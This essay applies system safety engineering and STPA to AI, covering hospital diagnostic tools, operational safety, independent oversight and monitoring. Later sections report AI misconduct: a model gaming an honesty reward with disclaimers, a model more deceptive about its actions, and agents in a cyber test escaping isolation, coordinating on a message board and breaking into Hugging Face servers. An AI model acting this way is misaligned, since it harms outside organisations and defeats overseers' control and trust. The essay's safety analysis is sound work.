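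The best-known account of this view is Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). Its main claim, as quoted in the essay *System safety engineering* (2014), is that "safety is a system property, not a component property". For example, two well-built aircraft can fly dangerously close together, and inspecting either one would not reveal the danger.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes several accidents in which no part failed. In one, rental cars stopped ferries from running in Washington State. The rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. Every car on a ferry moves with its engine off, so the rental cars would not start in port and tow trucks had to drag them off.

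The Mars Polar Lander was a more expensive case. Its software was meant to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected touchdown. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not mention this, so the engines stopped while the spacecraft was still 40 metres above the surface.

Engineers traditionally split a system into parts, estimate how often each part fails, and combine the estimates. Leveson and Thomas think this method works well when the parts act independently, as they more or less did in older electromechanical machines. The method would not have saved the lander, because none of its parts failed.

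Reliability means that a part does what its specification requires. One of Leveson's lessons is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, illustrates both points with AI examples. Weather models often get the forecast wrong, but pilots cope because they receive new measurements and train for sudden changes. Facial recognition can work perfectly and still help a malicious government persecute people.

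### Safety as control

Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which can be a person, a program or an organisation, acts on a process and gets feedback from it. The controller has a "process model", which represents the state of the process. Accidents happen when the controls fail to keep the system within safe limits, often because the process model is wrong.

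According to *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024), the lander crashed because vibration in its legs produced a touchdown signal, so the computer's process model indicated that the spacecraft had landed. The computer then cut the thrusters, which would have been the right command a few moments later.

STAMP still covers broken parts, but it also covers unsafe interactions between working ones. It counts physical locks, training, regulation and insurance among its controls, so an analysis of a hospital can include the staff rota as well as the software.

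### An emergency room in four steps

Leveson built STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) on this model as a method for finding hazards before an accident. Suppose a small rural hospital wants to use a language model in its emergency room. A nurse types in a patient's symptoms, the tool suggests diagnoses, and a doctor decides what to do.

The analysis begins with losses, which can be anything the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. The hospital might list a patient's death or avoidable injury, a leak of private records, and being unable to treat people who arrive.

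The analysts then list hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions, and it should be something the designers can influence. A nuclear plant's designers can prevent a release of radioactive material, for example, but they can't control the wind that carries it towards a city. The hospital's hazards might include these:

- A patient goes without urgent treatment until it is too late to work.
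- A patient receives a treatment that is dangerous in their condition.
- Someone without permission can read a patient's records.

"The model invents a symptom" is a possible cause of a hazard, so it is not on the list of hazards. Leveson and Thomas warn that people who start with causes tend to overlook the less obvious ones. Reversing each hazard gives a safety constraint, such as "patients must receive urgent treatment while it can still work".

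The next step is to draw the control structure, which shows who controls what and what feedback they get.

| Controller | Controls | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital managers | Staffing, rules for using the tool, whether to use it at all | Incident reports and audits |
| Supplier | The model and its updates | Error reports from hospitals |
| Doctor | Tests, treatment and discharge | Examination, test results, nurse's notes, the tool's suggestions |
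| Nurse | Giving drugs, entering symptoms | Monitors and what the patient says |

Drawing this up already reveals a gap in feedback. A patient sent home with a missed stroke may go to a different hospital, in which case neither the first hospital nor the supplier learns of the mistake.

The tool only informs the doctor, so it is not in the first column. If nurses start sending patients home on its advice at night, when no doctor is on duty, it becomes a controller too.

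In the third step, the analysts work out when each control action would be unsafe. For example, a drug that dissolves blood clots can limit the damage from a stroke caused by a clot if the patient gets it within a few hours, but it can kill a patient whose stroke comes from bleeding in the brain. Doctors need a scan to tell the two apart.

| What goes wrong | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| The action is missing | The doctor doesn't order the drug for a patient with a clot who could still benefit |
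| The action itself is harmful | The doctor orders the drug for a patient with bleeding in the brain |
| The timing or order is wrong | The doctor orders the drug before seeing the scan, or after the time limit |
| The duration is wrong | The doctor stops the infusion early for no medical reason, or continues it after signs of bleeding |

Leveson and Thomas say these four categories are provably complete. A wrong dose belongs in the second category. Each entry must state the circumstances in which it applies, since nobody would stock a drug that was always unsafe to give.

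The last step is to explain how each unsafe action could happen. Suppose a patient arrives dizzy, vomiting and unsteady, which could mean an inner-ear infection or a stroke. The nurse fills in the form, which doesn't ask when the symptoms began. The tool lists the infection first because it is more common. The doctor, who has six other patients waiting, reads the top suggestion and sends the patient home. This is the omission in the first row, and it happened even though the tool worked as intended.

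| Cause | Constraint |
|---|---|
| The doctor's view of the patient came mostly from the tool | The doctor must record a first impression before seeing the suggestions |
| The form doesn't ask when the symptoms began | The tool must not rank diagnoses until the nurse has entered the time |
| The tool ranks diagnoses only by how common they are | The tool must flag any plausible diagnosis that needs treatment within hours |
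| The doctor orders the drug, but nobody on the night shift can open the cabinet | Every shift must include someone with access |

The table includes the cabinet because STPA also covers correct decisions that nobody carries out. Only the constraint on flagging urgent diagnoses concerns the quality of the tool's suggestions. If no doctor is present at night, the hospital can't meet the first constraint, so it has to find a doctor who can join by video or switch the tool off until morning.

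Parts of medicine already treat safety as a property of the whole system. *Safety III* reports that radiation therapy has started to apply modern safety engineering to diagnosis, treatment plans and the procedures for delivering the dose, as well as to the machine.

Hospital staff can use STPA to classify causes by both severity and type, because they can rank the losses by severity and trace every cause back to one of them. But Leveson and Thomas designed STPA for the worst case, and it doesn't estimate likelihood. Staff would trace both the locked cabinet and the misleading ranking back to a patient's death, even if one problem occurred every week and the other once in ten years.

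STPA's developers report that, in comparisons, it found every accident scenario that older methods found, plus many more, at a much lower cost. However, they are describing their own method. A hospital that can afford to fix only three problems would also still have to choose them from the longer list.

### A better model in a worse system

A worked example shows how much the procedure around a model can matter. Suppose two hospitals each see 1,000 stroke patients, and each scans a patient if either the model or the doctor suspects a stroke. Hospital 1 has the better model, but its doctors see the model's suggestions before they examine the patient and usually go along with them. The doctors at Hospital 2 examine the patient first.

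| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strokes the model misses | 20 | 50 |
| Share of those that the doctor also misses | 75% | 10% |
| Strokes that both miss | 15 | 5 |

Hospital 2's model makes two and a half times as many mistakes as the other hospital's, yet Hospital 2 misses a third as many strokes. A team that tested only the models would have recommended the hospital that misses more strokes.

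This result depends on the 10%, however. Some strokes are hard for everybody to recognise, and the model probably misses these too. If Hospital 2's doctors missed half of the 50, 25 patients would go without a scan, more than at the hospital with the better model. To find out which hospital is safer, people have to measure how often doctors and models make the same mistakes, not argue about whether safety belongs to models or systems.

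### Fraud accusations and a fatal crash

Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI. One is that a controller needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to act, a way to observe what is happening, and a model of how the process behaves.

He uses them to analyse the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Officials had used a risk classification system that discriminated by ethnicity and income. Many families fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes or cars. According to Dobbe, the system used illegitimate inputs, had no safeguards, and took no account of what a false accusation would do to a family.

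A more accurate classifier would have accused fewer innocent people, which matters a great deal at this scale. But each family it still accused would have been just as badly off without a proper way to contest the decision. Dobbe's analysis points to a constraint on the whole process: families must have legal protection when they disagree with the system.

Another lesson is that operators' errors are a product of their surroundings. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white trailer against a bright sky. US investigators accepted that both drivers had made errors, but found that Tesla's design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods and that the car could not have recognised a truck crossing its path.

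Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at an Austrian university whose pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. The simulator's software didn't reproduce the slight dip of the nose as a plane stops, so pilots pressed the brakes harder and for longer. Stronger pedals or stricter instructors would not have fixed this cause. Similarly, a hospital could miss the cause of an error by blaming the doctor who trusted an AI tool.

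### Hard disks, hot dogs and phishing emails

The software engineer Jeffrey Snover takes the argument furthest in *AI Safety Is a Category Error* (2026), claiming that an AI model is a component and that only systems can be safe or unsafe. He compares asking whether a model is safe to asking whether a hard disk is safe. If a disk holds the only copy of a hospital's records, the system is unsafe. Keeping copies in other data centres can make the system much safer, unless all the data centres are in Miami, where one hurricane could hit them all.

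His other example is an app that can only answer "hot dog" or "not hot dog". However capable its model is, the worst the app can do is give the wrong answer. If engineers put the same model in a rural emergency room with no doctor to check its diagnoses, patients could die.

Snover is right that the same model can be harmless in one place and deadly in another. But "components cannot be safe" is partly a choice of words. If a battery tends to catch fire, an aircraft designer can add a fireproof box, but most people would still call the battery unsafe and want its maker to fix it. The hot dog app is also an easy case because its designer has ruled out every other output, while a diagnostic tool has to be able to produce thousands of outputs, some of them dangerous.

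Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI safety is not a model property*, make a narrower argument, mostly about misuse. A phishing email and an ordinary email from a colleague may both tell someone to open an attachment before a deadline. The harm is in the attachment, which the model never sees, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences to be outside the model, as email scanners and lists of blocked websites already are.

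Their point about missing context still holds, but one of their examples is now dated. They argued in 2024 that information on making pathogens was already online and that the laboratory work was the hard part. Since then, developers have added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices. OpenAI's Astra has also found previously unreported software flaws. Limiting the model matters more when it gives attackers an ability they did not already have.

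Narayanan and Kapoor also allow exceptions. They think it makes sense to train models to refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them, and to study models when the worry is that people will rely on flawed medical advice. So they would support testing the emergency-room model itself, which Snover's slogan might seem to discourage. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, argues that the best place to intervene varies from case to case and that blanket rules don't help. Leveson's method is consistent with this, because a constraint can apply to any part of the system, including the model.

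### Borrowed words

Some safety engineers also object to how AI companies use terms from safety engineering. In aviation, a safety case argues that a system is safe for one specific use in a defined environment. If an AI developer writes one for a model with millions of unknown users, it has the same name but is much harder to check. Critics of military AI accuse companies of replacing established safety methods and terms with vaguer ones, which lets the companies set lower standards while still sounding rigorous.

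De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, studied what leading generative AI companies say publicly about safety. They conclude that this language helps establish the companies' authority and legitimacy. Such analysis can show who gets to define safety, but a company could describe its work in self-serving terms and still do it well. Borrowed terms such as "safety case" can even be useful, since a company that promises one gives outsiders a standard to hold it to.

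### No single use and no data sheet

The main objection to the system view is that a general-purpose model has no single context of use. Safety engineers find it hard to analyse even simple parts that can be used in different ways. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe an electric car motor that one of them advised on. Some cars might have one at each wheel and others only at the back, and analysing every arrangement was harder than analysing one actual design. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

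Dobbe concludes from this that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, and he suggests that simpler models will often suit safety-critical work better. He attributes the problem to what Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility". Software isn't limited by the strength of materials, as steel structures are, so developers keep adding functions until nobody understands what the software should do.

If safety depends on context, then calling a general-purpose model safe is incomplete, much like calling a drug safe without giving the dose, but "oxymoron" is too strong a word for it. His practical advice is better. A small program that scores stroke risk from eight fixed signs would be much easier to check than a language model, though it would be no help with a patient who has swallowed something unknown.

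The usual reply is that every organisation using the model has its own context, so a hospital can analyse its emergency room without knowing what a bakery does with the same model. This can be a lot of work. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York warns that building a system to compensate for a generative AI tool's failures may be more like writing custom software than using an off-the-shelf program, and that a use that seemed fine in a prototype may turn out not to be viable.

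That reply doesn't cover the parent who asks a chatbot about insulin at home, where there is no hospital to do the analysis and the developer is the only organisation with much control over what happens. Dobbe argues that once malfunctions are foreseeable, preventing the harm is the job of those who develop or deploy the system, not of lay users. The system view can therefore give developers more to do. Even someone who thinks that safety is never a property of a model has a reason to want the chatbot itself to check for recent insulin use.

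Engineers also don't know how often models fail, or when. A disk comes with a data sheet that gives its error rate and expected lifetime. Snover admits that AI has nothing comparable, only "categories of concern, not engineering inputs". Engineers can often predict that a disk will fail soon, but they can't yet reliably predict when a model will make something up. Snover calls turning these concerns into measurements the most important unsolved problem in the area.

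Snover's method is to learn a component's flaws and design around them, so he concedes a lot by saying that the first step is the hardest one today. STPA doesn't need failure rates, because it identifies ways an accident could happen, not their probability. Using it would lead the hospital to have doctors examine patients first. But it wouldn't show whether this left 5 strokes undetected or 25, which the hospital needs to know before deciding whether to use the tool.

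### An agent in the emergency room

The objection is stronger for AI agents, which choose their own actions. Suppose the hospital upgrades its tool to an agent that can order tests and edit records, and tells it to reduce waiting times. The agent might find that marking patients as "seen" immediately shortens the queue. The designers assumed the software could affect patients only through the doctor, which is no longer true.

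Leveson and Thomas give a partial answer when they say that a control structure "does not assume obedience". Pilots sometimes disregard air traffic control, occasionally for good reasons, and analysts have to plan for that. If the analysts had listed "mark as seen" among the agent's possible actions, they would have noticed that the action is unsafe when nobody has examined the patient, and could have reserved it for staff.

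This works if the agent chooses from a list of 40 actions. No one can list everything an agent could do if it can write and run its own programs, so the designers have to limit what those programs can reach. For security, Leveson and Thomas also have analysts work out how an attacker could forge, block or intercept each command and signal. Analysts could treat the agent itself as a possible attacker. These measures still fail if the agent gets past the limits, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face from a test that was supposed to isolate them.

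If a model behaves well only during tests, the people in charge are getting false feedback, in Leveson's terms. STPA has a category for this, so analysts can list the problem and require a second source of evidence. But they would need research on models to find out what that source could be. Supporters of a separate field have this research in mind, and system safety has no substitute for it.

### Upstream and downstream

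McDermid and colleagues accept both "upstream" and "downstream" safety work. Upstream work is done on general-purpose models, such as testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks. Downstream work is traditional safety engineering, which assesses a product where people will use it. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home must not press too hard on a frail resident, while the same robot in a factory mainly endangers maintenance workers, who need to be able to disable it before they start work.

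Upstream researchers know what a model can do, but usually not where people will use it. Downstream engineers know the setting, but their methods don't work for models this complex. They also do much of their analysis by hand, which is too slow for the number of uses and the frequency of updates.

The two sides also have very different ideas of an acceptable failure rate. Downstream, the target can be one unsafe failure per million operations or hours. McDermid and colleagues note that attempts to bypass a model's safeguards can have success rates in the tens of percent. Even Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of such requests in OpenAI's test, or 85,000 in a million. The figures are not directly comparable, because OpenAI chose requests meant to defeat the safeguards, and answering one does not necessarily cause an accident. But a hospital that relied on refusals alone would fall far short of what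 safety engineers expect.

McDermid and colleagues suggest connecting the two kinds of work through classes of deviation, the general ways a model can depart from what people intend. Safety engineers already use prompts such as "omission", "commission", "too much" and "other than" to find hazards in chemical plants. For the diagnostic tool, an omission would be to leave out a stroke, and a commission would be to suggest a disease the patient doesn't have. "Too much" could be a list of 30 diagnoses that nobody has time to read, and "other than" could be advice based on another patient's record.

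The developer could measure how often the model makes each kind of error and what tends to cause it, and the hospital could work out how each would affect its patients. This would be a start on the data sheet Snover wants. McDermid and colleagues call the idea speculative, and it requires developers to share results they may prefer to keep private.

Downstream engineers can also help developers avoid false confidence in layers of protection. Suppose a model misses 2% of strokes, and the supplier adds a second model to check it, which also misses 2%. If their errors are independent, the pair misses 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%, which is 4 strokes in 10,000. If both come from the same underlying model, they could miss the same 200 in 10,000. Engineers call this a common mode failure. It is a particular worry for proposals to have one AI system check another, since similar training data could lead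 both to make the same mistakes.

McDermid and colleagues propose a similar division for regulation. Existing regulators would handle AI in their own sectors, such as shipping, while national AI regulators would advise them and watch for problems that cross sectors. Their example is a simultaneous failure of the booking systems for every form of transport.

A safety engineer who also campaigns about existential risk from AI has come to much the same view through practice. The engineer writes that many traditional safety professionals underestimate how new the alignment problem is, while many AI researchers dismiss decades of experience with dangerous systems. In the engineer's view, safety cases will not solve alignment, but it would be madness to work on alignment without them. The emergency room needs both, because a hospital can't write a sound safety case around a model that behaves differently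 in tests than in use, and a perfectly aligned model can still miss a stroke if nobody tells it when the dizziness began.

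## Safety as daily operations, and who should be in charge of it

A safety case describes a system at the time of writing. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie its argument to "a given context", so the argument may no longer hold if the supplier updates the model or a hospital using it cuts its night shift.

Operational safety is the routine work of keeping a system safe while it changes. People monitor the system in use, report and investigate incidents, check changes before making them, and keep the safety case up to date. A named person also has the authority to stop a release.

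### One update, from proposal to release

Suppose a chatbot developer wants to fix the insulin problem by training its model to ask about recent doses before it recommends a correction.

The engineer who proposes the update writes down what will change and what could get worse. A child whose blood sugar is already low needs sugar at once, and a model that has learned to ask about insulin first might delay the parent in giving it. So the team adds low blood sugar readings to its tests.

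Before training starts, a reviewer checks what the training will reward. If the model earns points for any mention of earlier insulin, it could learn to put a stock warning in every answer and never ask the question. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar problem from February 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview gamed a reward for honesty during training by piling on disclaimers. Anthropic threw away three days of training and changed the training environments, which are the tasks a model practises on and the rules for scoring them.

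The team then updates the safety case, claiming that unsafe answers fall to 2% in tests and that parents of children with low readings still get urgent advice. A reviewer from outside the team checks this for flaws and notices that every test question used American units. For the same blood sugar level, a British parent would type 15 where an American would type 270. If the model treated the 15 as an American reading, it would respond as if the child's blood sugar were dangerously low and might recommend sugar. The team therefore adds British readings and retrains the model.

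An executive who has the power to refuse the update approves it for 1% of users, on condition that the rollout stops if more than 3% of answers are unsafe. In the first week, reviewers check 2,000 answers to glucose questions and find that 100 (5%) are unsafe, so the executive stops the rollout.

One parent reported that she had told the chatbot early in a long conversation that her son had just had insulin, and that it later recommended more. She phoned a nurse before giving him any, so nobody was hurt. That same week, another team had reduced how much of a conversation the model could see, to save computing costs. Each change had passed its own tests, but the model could no longer see her early message when it recommended more insulin.

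The developer restores the longer memory and adds to the safety case the assumption that the model can see the whole conversation. Anyone who wants to change the memory must now consult the person responsible for the safety case. The rollout then restarts at 1%.

A fixed review date would probably have missed this problem. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits under EU rules to review its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must also revise a report when further training changes what a model can do or a new connection to other software raises the risk. The second rule is more useful here, but only if somebody notices the change.

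### Too many alarms

Monitoring also takes a lot of staff. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's monitoring system for models that use tools. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything worrying to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

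Suppose a monitor checks 1 million agent runs a day, of which 10 are dangerous. It catches nine of them and wrongly flags one harmless run in a thousand, or about 1,000. Staff then get about 1,009 alerts a day, fewer than 1% of them real. That is about 42 an hour, and if each takes half an hour to review, 21 people have to be on duty day and night. OpenAI's automated investigators should reduce this number, but only by deciding which alerts to keep from human reviewers.

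People who get mostly false alarms will probably start dismissing real ones. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments, which then stayed in use too long. By spring 2026, it was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April, it froze changes to them for about a month, flagged more than 10% of those in use, and reinstated each flagged one only after somebody had fixed it. It is now tightening the rules for dismissing a warning.

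### Separate knowledge, separate team

Even if safety is a distinct body of knowledge, the people who have that knowledge and do the work don't have to be on a separate team.

Someone who believes that AI safety takes rare expertise may still want the experts in every product team. Anaesthetists, for example, have years of specialist training, but they work beside the surgeon and not in a department that inspects the operation afterwards. Someone who believes that any good engineer could do safety work may still want a different engineer to check it. Auditors know much the same things as accountants, but a company's auditors come from another firm because people don't generally trust a company to check its own books.

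### NASA's silent safety staff

The argument for independence is that designers should not certify their own work. Even honest designers may miss a flaw because they share the assumptions that produced it, and they usually have a deadline.

The best-known evidence comes from the space shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up on re-entry in 2003 and killed its crew of seven. Foam from the fuel tank had hit the wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that NASA's organisational culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam. NASA had told investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, but safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis and did not speak up about a long history of debris strikes.

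NASA had separate safety offices, which Congress had required after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, but their money came from the programmes they were supposed to oversee. After the *Challenger* disaster in 1986, a presidential commission called for an independent office with direct authority over safety. NASA created an office within months but didn't give its head that authority, and much of the safety work still depended on other programmes for funding. Government auditors criticised this funding arrangement in 1990, and NASA still hadn't changed it when *Columbia* was lost.

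The board recommended an independent technical authority. Its duties, as reproduced by Spaceflight Now, include verifying that a shuttle is ready to launch and deciding "what is and is not an anomalous event". Only this authority could waive a technical standard, and NASA headquarters would fund it directly. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as the journalist Graham Warwick reported. The power to decide what counts as an anomaly matters because shuttle managers had come to treat foam strikes as normal, and whoever dismisses an AI monitor's alerts has a similar power.

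NASA later put an Independent Technical Authority in its Chief Engineer's office, outside the shuttle programme's chain of command. A task group judged that this met the board's intent, according to a status report on the space news site SpaceRef. The authority was independent of the programme but not of NASA, whose leaders still cared about the launch schedule. *Columbia* is also a single case. It shows that a safety office without its own money or authority can fail, but not that a stronger one would have saved the crew.

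### Keeping safety with the engineers

A separate team lets engineers treat safety as someone else's job. In the insulin example, the engineer who wrote the update was well placed to think of children with low blood sugar. If she had left that to a safety team, the team might not have seen the update until the day before release, when any fix would have delayed it.

Working together also gives researchers faster feedback. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes a safety research team that works closely with the staff who build protections for released models, so the researchers can quickly find out whether their methods work in real products.

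The *Columbia* report also supports this side. During the flight, a team of qualified engineers analysed the foam strike, but it had little direct connection to the managers running the mission. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called this the most compelling reason for the poor communication. An independent safety office would have the same problem if it were left out of meetings.

David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches, resigned in 2026 and blamed the company's culture. In People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*, he says AI companies "need to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports", with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says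 'time for trial and error is over'*. Robinson wants people to look deeper than rules, but nuclear plants and airports also have inspectors who don't work for them, so his comparison supports independent inspection as well as a change in culture.

The two arguments concern different tasks, so they conflict less than they seem to. The people who find and fix hazards need to know the product and be involved from the start, but someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the launch needs to decide whether the result is good enough.

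### What happened to Superalignment

Opponents of separate teams also point out that a company can overrule or dissolve them. Their usual example is OpenAI's Superalignment team, founded in 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of its computing power. In May 2024, it disbanded the team, and both leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, left. Leike said the team had not received the promised computing power, according to The Hindu's *ChapGPT-maker OpenAI partners with AI Safety Institute*.

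Altman later reaffirmed the 20% pledge, but for safety work across the company. TechRadar's *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government improve AI* points out that the original promise was to the team whose leaders had left. The broader pledge is much harder to check, because a company can count many kinds of work as safety.

No single team took over Superalignment's work. OpenAI moved some of the team's members to other research groups, which is closer to the integrated model. Another team, Preparedness, has existed since 2023 and applies the framework with the High and Critical levels. Its first head moved to a different job within a year, and in December 2025 OpenAI was advertising for a new head, according to the Greek news site Liberal.gr. OpenAI also has a head of safety systems, and the advisory group and the board committee review decisions under the framework.

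Superalignment was a research team with no power to stop a release, so its end is little evidence about whether independent approval works. It does show, as the auditors had said about NASA, that a team is weak when the managers it might inconvenience control its resources.

### Anthropic's 150 engineers

In 2026, after AI agents from both companies had broken into other organisations' systems, Anthropic and OpenAI described new arrangements for staffing and oversight.

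On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers had also switched from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams had paused most new features. These changes were part of an effort that began in early April, before Anthropic reported its own incidents in July. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

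The move was therefore temporary and largely over when the public heard about it. It quickly put many engineers on safety-related work, which a small separate team could not have done. But it missed the evaluations run by outside companies, where the incidents Anthropic reported in July took place. Anthropic had mostly reviewed samples of the records from those evaluations afterwards. It has since built a classifier that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

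### Outside evaluators move in

In September, Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic carried out much of its pledge within about a month. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, have company hardware, office space and access much like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs permission to publish.

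OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out many of the terms.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
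| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

These are useful projects, but they fall well short of an employee's access. thezvi notes that the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can choose which staff Apollo speaks to. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

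Employees may also be wary of talking. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, accusing them of sharing sensitive information, including with an outside review group, without following procedure. The researchers say they acted within their duties, and OpenAI denies dismissing people for raising concerns, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. Whoever is right, researchers who aren't sure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues.

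Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators' practice of stationing inspectors permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Unlike banks, both AI companies chose their evaluators and negotiated the terms, so although METR is independent of Anthropic's launch schedule, it still depends on Anthropic's willingness to keep it there.

### Safety cases before training continues

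OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star" because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. Requiring this documentation before training continues makes sense because OpenAI's agents had already done damage during internal testing.

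*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing a training run. Someone from another team writes a dissent report, and the training team must answer it. The safety case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI counts this in performance reviews. If a new security flaw could invalidate the safety case, OpenAI must be ready to pause every run that relies on it.

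Training also pauses automatically if nobody answers a priority alert in time. This improves on NASA's arrangement, in which a shuttle could fly because the safety staff had said nothing.

The vetoes give safety leaders more power than OpenAI's advisory group has, since management can reject the group's advice. But they are weaker than what the *Columbia* board wanted, because everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and the research leaders among them may want the run to go ahead.

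OpenAI said in September that it was still putting the guidelines into practice. By 18 November, it reported that it had introduced safety cases, was monitoring all internal use of frontier models with tools, and had restructured its research systems to cut training off from the internet. It was less definite about oversight, writing that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group.

OpenAI has also scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its leading model, after internal tests. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was more deceptive about what it had done and more inclined to go ahead without permission. The decision became public at about the same time as the guidelines, so it isn't evidence that the new procedure works. Altman described it as the normal course of business, since users would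 not have liked the model. The procedure would face a harder test if customers wanted a model that the head of safety refused to approve.

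## What the AI agent incidents of 2026 show about models and systems

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. Two months earlier, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the systems around the models had failed as well. If faulty environments caused the incidents of 2026, better system engineering should have prevented them. Work on models also matters if models behave differently under the same conditions, which can be true even of an incident that a faulty environment caused.

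### A test that spread to Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to exploit one specified flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string, or "flag", as proof. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work to see the models' full ability. It relied on isolated virtual computers to contain the agents.

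OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how the agents found previously unknown flaws in a shared internal service, reached the internet, and set up a message board. Although nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on dozens of its servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

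OpenAI also let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 used the message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

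Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. These shares don't show that the research model was more likely to attack. If OpenAI launched 19 times as many agents on the research model as on Sol, both models joined the attack at the same rate.

### Missing safeguards and missed warnings

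OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had not extended its strongest safeguards to all internal tests. Its products include instructions to stay within bounds and can have a second model review risky actions. OpenAI also had a monitor that looked for signs of trouble in models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests.

OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI has improved its monitoring with this incident in mind. An alert also only helps if someone acts on it, and staff had already seen several signs of trouble.

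| Date | What OpenAI staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Message board activity and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not realise its significance |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which they traced to the cyber test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the shared service | Staff closed the known flaws, rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
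| 19 July | Unusual activity involving the same service | Staff investigated, linked it to Hugging Face the next day, and stopped the test |

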